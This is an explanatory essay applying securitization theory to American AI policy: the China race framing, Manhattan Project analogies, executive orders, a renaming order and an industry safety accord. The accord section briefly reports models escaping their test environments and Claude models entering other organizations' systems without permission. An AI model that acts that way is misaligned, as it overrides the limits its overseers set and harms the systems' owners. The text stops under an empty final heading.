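# Securitization theory and the military framing of national AI programs

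## What securitization theory says and which AI programs it is applied to

Securitization theory, which comes from security studies, seeks to explain how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. It is unrelated to financial securitization, the bundling of loans into tradable assets. The Copenhagen School, named after the city's peace research institute where many of its members worked, developed the theory. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by its best-known members, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the standard statement of it. The theory can be used to examine claims, made since 2024 by American officials, a congressional commission and several independent authors, that advanced AI is a contest the United States must win to stay safe. Some of them take the Manhattan Project as their model.

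### A quarrel over the word "security"

The theory grew out of a dispute at the end of the Cold War between traditional scholars, who wanted security studies to stay focused on military force, and reformers, who wanted it to include poverty, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that the reformers had kept two of the traditional scholars' bad assumptions: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better.

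Wæver's worry was partly practical. Once someone calls pollution a security problem, people start to think in terms of threat and defense, with the state in charge, and that is not always an improvement. And if every good thing becomes a kind of security, the word stops meaning much. He therefore kept the classical core of the idea (urgency, a threat to sovereignty, a state claiming extraordinary means) and treated it as a pattern of argument that elites can apply to almost any subject. The 1998 book combined this with Buzan's division of security into military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. The theory spread quickly, though less in the United States than elsewhere, as Baele and Thomson note in *Securitization Theory*. American AI policy now provides a lot of material for it.

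### The scale and the elements

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and nobody debates it. A politicized issue is part of ordinary public policy, so governments make decisions about it and spend money on it, and opponents argue back. When an issue is securitized, officials handle it quickly, with little debate, and may break legal and social rules that would otherwise bind them. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, found that very few issues are non-politicized, since states regulate nearly everything. They proposed reserving the category for matters that specialists settle by technical consensus, out of sight of politicians and the press. An obscure grant program for machine learning would fit that description.

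An issue can move to the top of the scale when a speaker with some authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something, called the *referent object*. The referent object is often the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) also lists industries, religious communities and even single species. The declaration is a *securitizing move*, and it becomes securitization only if the *audience* accepts it. The audience is the people whose agreement the speaker needs, though researchers still argue about who they are. Once they accept, the speaker can break or suspend normal rules through *extraordinary measures*, such as emergency powers, secrecy or spending without the usual scrutiny.

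Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 has all the parts of a securitization. Prime Minister Tony Blair was the speaker, and the threat was Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, though inspectors later found no stockpiles. The referent object was the safety of Britain and its allies, and the extraordinary measure was war. Blair had more than one audience to persuade, but Parliament's agreement was enough. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reports, drawing on work by Paul Roe, that Parliament gave its formal agreement but the public never gave the war its moral support.

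Deciding how much acceptance counts as success takes judgment. The 1998 book required a threat to be salient enough to have substantial political effects, and it excluded cyber security on that basis. The Pentagon had warned that hackers could wreck critical infrastructure, but the book found "no cascading effects on other security issues." Eleven years later, Hansen and Nissenbaum reached the opposite conclusion. They cited President Clinton's 1996 commission on infrastructure protection, the prominence of cyber security in the Department of Homeland Security, a 2003 national strategy, and a NATO-backed defense center in Estonia. The commission is weaker evidence for the reversal, since it already existed when the 1998 book came out, but the rest is hard to dismiss.

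The cyber case is useful for thinking about AI because the feared disaster lay almost wholly in the future. During the Cold War, people who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, but those who warned of digital catastrophe had no such precedent, so they used the analogy of an "electronic Pearl Harbor." Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that the lack of precedent both weakened and strengthened these warnings. Critics could call them exaggerated, but nobody could show that the disaster would not come, and its predicted scale made ignoring the warnings look reckless.

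### Leaving the truth of the threat aside

The theory is not meant to settle how dangerous hackers really were. The Copenhagen School borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. Such a sentence is neither true nor false, though it can fail to take effect if the circumstances are wrong. Wæver treats saying "security" as an act of this kind. As Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, the question then shifts from whether a threat exists to what happens because someone says it does.

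Securitization theory's approach is reasonable partly because the size of a danger is a poor guide to how states treat it. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out. Yet people accept the accidents as a fact of life, while governments have answered terrorism with mass surveillance, suspended civil rights and war.

Wæver's other reason concerns power. An official who names a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it, and the state and its elites ultimately decide when that right applies. Wæver deliberately puts this bluntly, writing that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so." He rejects the common objection that a government is passing off its own interests as national security, because it assumes an authentic security that can be defined without the elites. In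 his view, every attempt to define the people's objective interests in that way has failed. Many people would dispute that strong claim, but even without it, the narrower point holds that the special right comes with the label, whether the danger is grave or imaginary.

Securitization theory leaves open whether a threat is real, so it can be applied to real threats too, such as a foreign army crossing the border. Wæver adds that the word "security" will not stop that army unless the state also has the strength to resist. In the case of AI, a researcher can trace how a claim about Chinese progress affects an American budget without first working out how advanced China's AI is. Critics fault the theory for not addressing whether the emergency was worth declaring.

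The school does prefer *desecuritization*, though, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary political bargaining. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" and his model was détente in the 1970s and 1980s. Communist governments in Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact with the West as a danger to the state. Western politicians such as Willy Brandt reasoned that those governments would invoke security less often if they felt safer, so they tried to stabilize the status quo in order to overcome it.

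### What helps a move succeed

Stritzel sets out the conditions that, according to the 1998 book, make an audience more likely to agree. The speaker has to follow the grammar of security by claiming that survival is at stake, that the matter comes before all others, and that time is short. The book describes the result as a plot with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. The speaker's position also matters, since people already accept some officials, such as defense ministers, as voices on security. The features of the threat matter too, because it is easier to alarm people about something they already associate with danger, such as tanks.

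An appeal to security can fail even under good conditions, and the failure that interests Wæver most is the collapse of the Eastern European regimes in 1989. For decades their leaders could meet a challenge by calling for order in the name of security, in the last resort "with the help of friends with tanks." Wæver argues that this suddenly stopped working because of a new loss of belief inside the elite. When the final crisis came, nobody wanted to take the lead and call the others to order. In his view, bad economic results do not explain the change, because the regimes had lacked legitimacy for a very long time.

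Stritzel thinks these conditions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. If the utterance itself makes something a security issue, the speaker's existing authority should not matter much. If that authority does matter, securitization is a social process with a history, and a researcher has to study the setting as well as the speech. He prefers the process version, which also seems to fit national AI programs better, because American claims about AI supremacy are made in a country that already has an enormous defense establishment and a rival that both parties worry about.

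### Why the military sector is different

Following Buzan, Wæver explains that military threats historically came first because they arrived swiftly, provoked outrage at foul play, and left a defeated state at the conqueror's mercy. He adds an argument from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. In war each side tries to force its will on the other, so each has reason to use everything it has, and the contest tends toward extremes. The same logic can apply without weapons, wherever two sides treat a contest as the one that decides all later questions. It applies fully to a race for AI against a rival state, but mostly not to environmental damage, which is generally unintentional and involves no opposing will to defeat.

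The 1998 book distinguishes ad hoc securitization, where a speaker makes the case from scratch, from *institutionalized* securitization, where a threat has persisted and the sense of urgency has been built into permanent organizations and routines. The military sector is the clearest example. States have lived with the possibility of invasion for centuries and have built armies, ministries and procedures to meet it. Nobody has to argue each year that war plans should be secret or that defense deserves priority, because the word "defense" already implies both. According to the book, the word "dikes" has the same effect in the Netherlands. Some of this work is not publicly debated at all, such as the American "black programs" that do not appear in the published budget.

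Whether AI counts as a military subject matters because an official who can place AI research under defense inherits permissions that earlier generations fought over, while the head of a civilian program has to argue for each exemption and all of its funding. Buzan, in *The Changing Agenda of Military Security*, finds that after September 11, 2001, securitization in the military sector moved from its classical, state-centered form toward a more mixed set of actors and referent objects. Talk of an AI race with China returns to the older form of one state against another, which military institutions know best.

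### The American programs

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and the congressional commission that called for an AGI program in 2024 defined it more strictly, as systems that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. A *national AI program* is a state-led or state-directed effort, under way or proposed, to develop or acquire advanced AI. The term excludes Stargate, the data-center venture that President Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, because private companies run it and pay for it.

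E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking of any security claim: security for whom, from what, and by whom? The answers vary more than one might expect across the main American proposals and programs:

- **June 2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness*, which predicts a government-run AGI project and argues for one.
- **October 24, 2024:** President Biden signs a national security memorandum on keeping the American lead in AI and using it in defense and intelligence.
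- **November 19, 2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- **January 23, 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order that makes American "global AI dominance" official policy.
- **March 2025:** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang publish *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejects a Manhattan Project for AGI and proposes deterrence between rival states.
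- **July 23, 2025:** The White House releases its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
- **November 24, 2025:** Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI, and compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.
- **December 18, 2025:** Trump signs a defense authorization act that orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.
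- **January 9, 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issues a strategy for an "AI-first" military.

Only some of these have staff and money. An essay is at most a securitizing move, and a commission can recommend a program but cannot fund it. Most of them share the *superiority rationale*, the argument that a state must lead in AI because leadership determines military or geopolitical power.

It is less clear how much that argument affects a program once it exists. On the *packaging reading*, people use superiority language to win money and support, and the scientists and engineers then work much as they would have anyway. On the *binding reading*, the language commits a program to military aims, which then set its priorities. The Genesis Mission could fit either reading. Its founding order is mostly about scientific discovery but opens with a comparison to the building of the atomic bomb.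 That comparison may only help win support, or it may determine what the laboratories are working on in five years.

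## How official texts turn AI into a matter of national survival

The table breaks three American texts down into the parts of a securitizing move. The commission's recommendation comes closest to having all of them, though readers have to infer some, while the renaming order has almost none.

| | Commission recommendation (November 2024) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Renaming order (September 2026) |
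|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A commission that advises Congress on China | President Trump and three senior officials | President Trump |
| Threat | China reaches AGI first | Competitors overtake the United States in AI | None |
| Referent object | The United States, by implication | American technological dominance, and national security through it | None |
| Urgency | A race, with a wartime project as the model | A race already under way | None, beyond a 60-day deadline for a draft definition |
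| Measure requested | A federally funded AGI program with first claim on supplies | More than 90 federal actions, mostly on regulation, construction and exports | A new term in federal documents |

### The commission's request

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how economic ties with China affect American security, so its members approach every subject, including AI, through the rivalry with China. In November 2024 they asked Congress for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rebecca Gibbons quotes this phrase in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), an essay for the security site War on the Rocks.

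The commissioners also wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. They asked for the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority levels in defense purchasing. A company has to fill a DX-rated order ahead of any order without that rating. A chip maker would therefore have to serve the AGI program before its civilian customers and before most of the Pentagon's own orders. The law already provides for such ratings, but the commissioners were still asking to set normal rules aside.

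The recommendation contains much less about whether the race exists. It defines AGI and lists actions, but it gives no evidence that Beijing has a similar program and no estimate of how close either country is to AGI. Instead, it relies on the word "racing" to imply a rival. The commissioners also don't explain in the recommendation what would happen to the United States if China reached AGI first. They describe only one part of the 1998 book's plot in some detail, the way out, and leave the rest almost entirely to the words "Manhattan Project."

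### Dominance as a security imperative

The White House reached its strongest wording in two steps, beginning with Trump's order of January 23, 2025. The order made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security," with security listed last (Federal Register, 2025). It also gave a group of advisers 180 days to write an action plan and put the president's national security adviser among the officials in charge.

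When the AI Action Plan appeared that July, Trump's opening statement called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Dominance had previously been a means to several ends. A preface is limited evidence, but the change matters for securitization theory because an imperative leaves less room for weighing dominance against other goods.

The plan also has an unusual referent object, a lead over other countries, which is in danger whenever a rival improves. A government that treats its lead as a matter of survival will have trouble ever declaring the danger over.

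Most of the plan's actions, however, are ordinary policy, such as training workers, speeding up permits for data centers and helping American companies sell AI abroad. Some of the security items are precautions, such as testing whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. But one would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. A member of Congress could support nearly all the other actions without believing that the nation's survival was at stake.

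### A new name for the same technology

The order of September 29, 2026 began with Trump's complaint at the UN General Assembly the week before that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence." *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Followers could not vote to keep the old name, and the order cites no other consultation.

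The White House's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), now requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

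The order also borrows its definition from the statute, as Trump's January 2025 order did. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. A spam filter fits that description, so it now counts as super intelligence in federal correspondence. In *AI by any other name?*, a guide for privacy and AI governance professionals, Dickey calls the immediate change linguistic.

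The statutory definition of AI could still change. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition of super intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the current one. The deadline fell on November 28, and a week later there was no public sign of a draft. Wiley expected Kratsios to build on his September 23 speech to the UN Security Council. In it he stressed economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international governance structures that could hold back innovation.

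Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied with the name change but that several departments were using both "super intelligence" and "AI." The State Department calls Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains, a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence," then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their descriptions.

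California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence." Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near actual superintelligence. Trump has called people who stick with the old term "the enemy."

### Whether a renaming can securitize

Trump's signature made "super intelligence" the official name, so his order performs an act through words, as the bridegroom's vow does in Austin's example. But naming something is not the same as declaring an emergency, and the order contains neither a threat nor anything whose survival is at stake.

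The reasons Giella quotes from the order all concern the technology's promise, including "the limitless opportunities" it creates for Americans. Trump presented the order together with an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

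When Trump moved to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence," he could easily have sounded an alarm, since OpenAI had just cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, according to a photo caption in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Jason Blazakis argues in the article that the renaming is about more than the name, because it brings Trump into a debate over whether AI leads to utopia or catastrophe. Researchers already used "superintelligence" for machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field, and some, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, expect that building them could end in human extinction.

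Blazakis is right about the word's history, but the order does not obviously make the word more frightening, and applying it to every spam filter may make it less so. Trump has expressed only a little worry when explaining the name, saying in early December that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people have to be a bit careful.

A better candidate for a securitizing move came a few days after the order, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also belong to it. Giella calls it a task force and reports that it has since announced guidance on AI compliance, which is a fairly mild step. Still, the appointment brings AI closer to emergency treatment than the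 new vocabulary does, and would do so even without that vocabulary, because an intelligence chief works in institutions where secrecy is routine.

At the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. This was a nearly textbook securitizing move, although Sanders cannot carry it out alone. The renaming, by contrast, is at most preparation for one. If officials get used to the idea that they are dealing with something beyond human intelligence, the next person who wants emergency powers over it will not have to justify them as much.

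### Threats and risks

Governments worry about many dangers without naming an enemy, and the original securitization theory doesn't account for these dangers well. In 2012, Olaf Corry proposed the concept of "riskification" to cover them in his work on climate policy. Mark Rhinard and colleagues set out a three-way scheme in a 2024 study of how countries adapt to climate change. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapted that scheme to American texts about AI.

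In a *threat framing*, someone or something is about to directly harm a thing people value. This framing calls for defense and can justify secrecy and unconstrained action. In a *risk framing*, conditions exist that could lead to harm, and the response is to govern them better, with precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, people treat the issue as one good among others and make trade-offs.

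A town below a dam could face all of these. If the mayor warns that saboteurs are on their way to blow up the dam, the town needs guards and perhaps a curfew. If engineers warn that the concrete is aging, the dam needs inspections and a wider spillway. If the council is debating whether the money would do more good in the schools, the dam is an ordinary budget item.

The opening of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is a good example of risk framing. It lists harms that irresponsible use of AI could bring, starting with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, then lost jobs and weaker competition. Risks to national security come last, and the list includes no mention of a rival country.

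Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still count this as securitization, in a risk-based form. They reason that the order treated AI differently from other risks and named national security as something to protect. But they concede that one of its main requirements, that developers of the largest models report on training and test results, resembles what aviation and drug companies already do. On that evidence, the order looks more like ordinary regulation with some security language in it, and Wæver's stricter usage seems better here.

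Because a risk is never defeated, risk framing lets officials go on managing it indefinitely, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that insecurity may come to feel permanent. They still prefer this framing because it suits long-term planning and gives rival states less reason to treat each other as the danger.

### What a count of words can show

The study covers 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk," "adversary" and "militarization." They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading, then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. Across all the texts, "security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary."

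The pairings fit the theory reasonably well. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, but only 7 times with "threat" and once with "adversary." "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, but it also appeared with "risk" 27 times, so writers talk about risk in military settings too.

The sharpest contrast is between Biden's 2023 order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress:

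| Share of all codings in the document | National Security Commission on AI | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference largely to the kind of institution that wrote each document. A security commission writes about adversaries because that is its mandate, while executive departments mostly write about managing risks. Most of the threat-heavy documents also came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-heavy ones from Biden's, but they thought they had too little material to draw a conclusion from this. Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, for example, focused more on risk than on threats.

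Their government texts end in 2024, and later ones count against a purely institutional explanation, because the White House issued both the 2023 order and the Action Plan, less than two years apart, under different presidents. The subject of a text also matters. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on a June 2026 order, puts cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure alongside the usual aim of leading the world in AI.

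Counting codes mixes up a document's topic with its framing, and one of the study's own results shows how serious this problem is. The highest share for "militarization" that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 briefing on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff who explain issues to members of Congress and do not recommend policy. By this measure, their briefing is about four times as militarized as a report by a commission that was urging the government to act. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take the figure as a sign of greater focus on immediate threats, but a simpler explanation is that a briefing about military uses of AI will mention the military a lot, whatever its author thinks.

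The paper may also have miscited the text it analyzed. It cites the security commission's 2019 interim report and counts 696 references to China in it. That is a lot for a report of about a hundred pages, so the count may come from the commission's far longer final report, published in March 2021. If so, the text appeared under Biden, and the pattern the paper describes across administrations is weaker.

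The main comparison rests on two documents, and the article reports no check on whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. Counting passages also cannot show whether anyone accepted the claims in them. The study does support the more modest conclusion that official American writing on AI before 2025 was not all about enemies and that much of it treated AI as something to regulate. Outside government, most of the technical texts were about dangers to humanity as a whole, though Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was a prominent exception.

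### What the Manhattan Project adds

A count of coded passages would treat "Manhattan Project" as one among hundreds, though the phrase can replace most of an argument. The United States began the project in 1942, largely for fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. It spent about $2 billion, kept the project secret from most of Congress, and succeeded. The commissioners could therefore ask for a great deal with little evidence, because anyone who proposes a Manhattan Project for AI suggests a deadly rival, a finish line, and a method that has already worked once, without having to defend any of them.

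Other comparisons would not have this effect. Getting electricity ten years late, for example, made a country poorer but did not force it to surrender. Gibbons mentions that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and even contact with extraterrestrials, but she thinks the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," and that November the Genesis Mission's founding order, which Ballotpedia reproduces in *Launching the Genesis Mission*, used the comparison again.

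People who invoke the Manhattan Project tend to leave out that it continued after the threat its founders had in mind was gone. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work went on, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

It is also unclear what would count as winning a race to AGI. Everyone at the test site in July 1945 could see whether the bomb had exploded, but people disagree about what AGI is, so two governments could each believe they had won, or each believe they were about to lose.

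Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have neglected who controls the technology, how safety works, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She does see some value in the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies also make decisions, more or less alone, that could eventually harm millions of people. In both cases, the public has good reason to worry about so few people having so much responsibility.

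AI differs from nuclear weapons in how it causes harm. A launch order can kill vast numbers of people within half an hour. When a company releases an AI model, the harm comes later, when other people use the model for biological weapons, cyberattacks or market manipulation. Gibbons quotes two other experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a technology that anyone can use and improve. A race to build the most capable system does not reduce the danger of misuse, and may increase it if developers release models sooner to stay ahead.

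Gibbons takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but she concludes that the U.S. government needs room and time to deal with them. This directly challenges the urgency in the commission's text, since a country in a race believes it has no time to spare. Her conclusion would probably not persuade someone who believed that China was a few months from AGI, so the argument again depends on evidence that the commission did not supply.

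Comparing AI to nuclear weapons does not commit anyone to a race either. Gibbons points out that people who want AI governance also draw on nuclear history, looking to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The commissioners took 1942 as their model, but they could have chosen 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty despite poor relations.

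## Whose agreement the claim needs

The commissioners could choose 1942 as their model, but they could not make anyone act on it. A securitizing move fails if its audience does not believe in the threat. It can also fail if the audience believes in the threat but rejects the remedy, and American public opinion on AI looks more like the second case.

### A gap in the theory

The 1998 book barely describes the audience. It requires only that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and doesn't explain how to measure this. Wæver has since called for a better definition, according to *'Securitization' revisited*. One proposal is to treat a change in policy as the sign that the audience agreed, but policies change by degrees, so a researcher still has to decide how much change is enough.

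In 2005 the political scientist Thierry Balzacq argued that a securitizing move is an attempt at persuasion, unlike a wedding vow, which takes effect when it is spoken. The speaker has to know what listeners already fear and want, and events outside the speech affect how they hear it. A warning about China might therefore persuade senators at a hearing but not residents at a town meeting about a data center.

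Mark Salter later divided the audience into four settings (popular, elite, technocratic and scientific), each with its own expectations. But his scheme doesn't show how the settings connect, and a speaker who wins over scientists may gain nothing if legislators control the money. *‘Securitization’ revisited* therefore recommends looking for the *enabling audience*, the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act. Its consent is often formal, such as a vote or an appropriation. This consent differs from the public's moral support, which Blair lacked when he went to war in Iraq.

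Some researchers, often grouped as the Paris School, doubt that a speaker has to persuade anyone. They study how officials can turn a subject into a security matter through the routine use of databases, border checks and ordinary laws. Researchers across the field have mostly studied successful attempts at securitization, so they know less about failed ones.

### Four audiences for AI

The enabling audience depends on the measure. Only Congress can appropriate the money for an AGI program like the one the commission wanted. The defense act of December 2025 orders something far smaller, a Pentagon steering committee. An executive order needs only the president's signature. The public has no direct say in either decision, so it matters mainly through elections and officials who watch the polls.

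Security agencies rarely have a vote, but they can supply or withhold classified evidence and trained staff. They also tend to gain when an issue is labeled a security matter. Their disputes are more often about which agency takes charge than about whether the label applies.

A government that wants a national AI program has to win over the companies or force them, because they own the most advanced models and employ most of the people who can build them. They are an unusual case because they also helped write the claim. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War," as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

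Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have also argued that democracies must stay ahead of China, as Buntz notes in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (2026). Company heads who agree that AI is a race may therefore not have needed persuading, so their agreement is weak evidence that the claim would persuade people who have no stake in it.

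### The order Trump did not sign in May

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, for fear that attackers would use it against critical infrastructure. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Most of the draft required the government to protect its own networks. One section invited companies to submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release, and it stated that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

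The White House invited the leaders of five companies to a signing ceremony on Thursday, May 21, but called it off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build rival models, made similar calls. All three argued that the review window would slow American labs against China. Sacks also feared that a voluntary scheme would become licensing, although he had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose it.

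Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead." There are more mundane explanations for the postponement. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, and one source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said Trump "just hates regulation." These could all be true. Even if China was not his real reason, Trump evidently thought it was the reason people would accept.

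Both sides made security claims. The officials who drafted the order feared hackers armed with AI, while the callers feared a Chinese lead, and for the moment the callers prevailed. This result fits poorly with securitization theory, under which an appeal to survival should widen the state's powers. Here the callers' appeal kept the state out of a review that would have been voluntary for companies.

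The enabling audience that day was Trump alone. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just urged him to make testing compulsory. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on AI risk, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. A few phone calls influenced him more than the appeal or the public support for testing.

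But the callers did not block the order for long, and on June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical one with a voluntary window of up to 30 days. The race argument had limited success: it delayed the measure by 12 days and probably helped to shorten the window.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that 90 days is a serious drawback in a fast-moving industry, and cite a recent three-month span in which companies released six models. They still think the security gain outweighed it. They also point out that cancelling the order would not have kept the government away from AI models, because officials were already getting access case by case through back channels. Opposing a formal review therefore helped preserve an informal one with fewer rules. Kahn reports, for example, that the White House had blocked Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies.

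### Experts as judges

Hansen and Nissenbaum's concept of *technification*, from their work on cyber security, fits the dispute over model testing. In technification, a speaker presents an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, which makes the experts' answer look politically neutral. Few outsiders can check a computer scientist's account of a threat, so the scientist gains authority over security policy that a general or a minister would normally have.

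The May draft would have put the National Security Agency in charge of a classified process for deciding which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." The draft went beyond measuring models, because it also let the government help choose "trusted partners" who would see a covered model early. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this would let officials pick winners and losers. A member of Congress who objected would have had trouble challenging a benchmark that the public could not see.

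The agencies readily accepted the danger but fought over who had the expertise to assess it. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead role through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models that companies volunteer. The intelligence agencies also wanted the role, and they had an advantage because the center's staff do not necessarily have access to classified information. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos.

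Technification also favors the companies. Anthropic built Mythos and was the first to judge it too dangerous for general release, so officials began with the developer's account of the threat. A company in that position can raise an alarm the government could not have raised alone, or play one down.

### An accord that a company head drafted

On September 29, 2026, the day Trump renamed AI, he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The accord followed several incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organizations' systems without permission.

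The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

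A bank's risk department would find this familiar. The layers are risk framing in almost pure form, and they require no emergency powers.

Zuckerberg came up with the accord, according to press reports that Stan (2026) summarizes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Huang then helped gather support. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft were at the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the text, but neither company signed. The accord sets no penalties or timeline.

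Trump called the agreement "morally binding." His position was nearly the reverse of Blair's in 2003, since he had a moral promise from the companies but no formal mandate. The signatories also disagreed about what they had promised. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," but Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled.

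In May Zuckerberg helped stop a voluntary review by government agencies, and in September he drafted a voluntary scheme that leaves the checking to companies and their auditors. Perhaps the summer's incidents changed his mind about how much checking the industry needed, but he still seems to want companies rather than government agencies to be in charge of it.

### What the public will and won't accept

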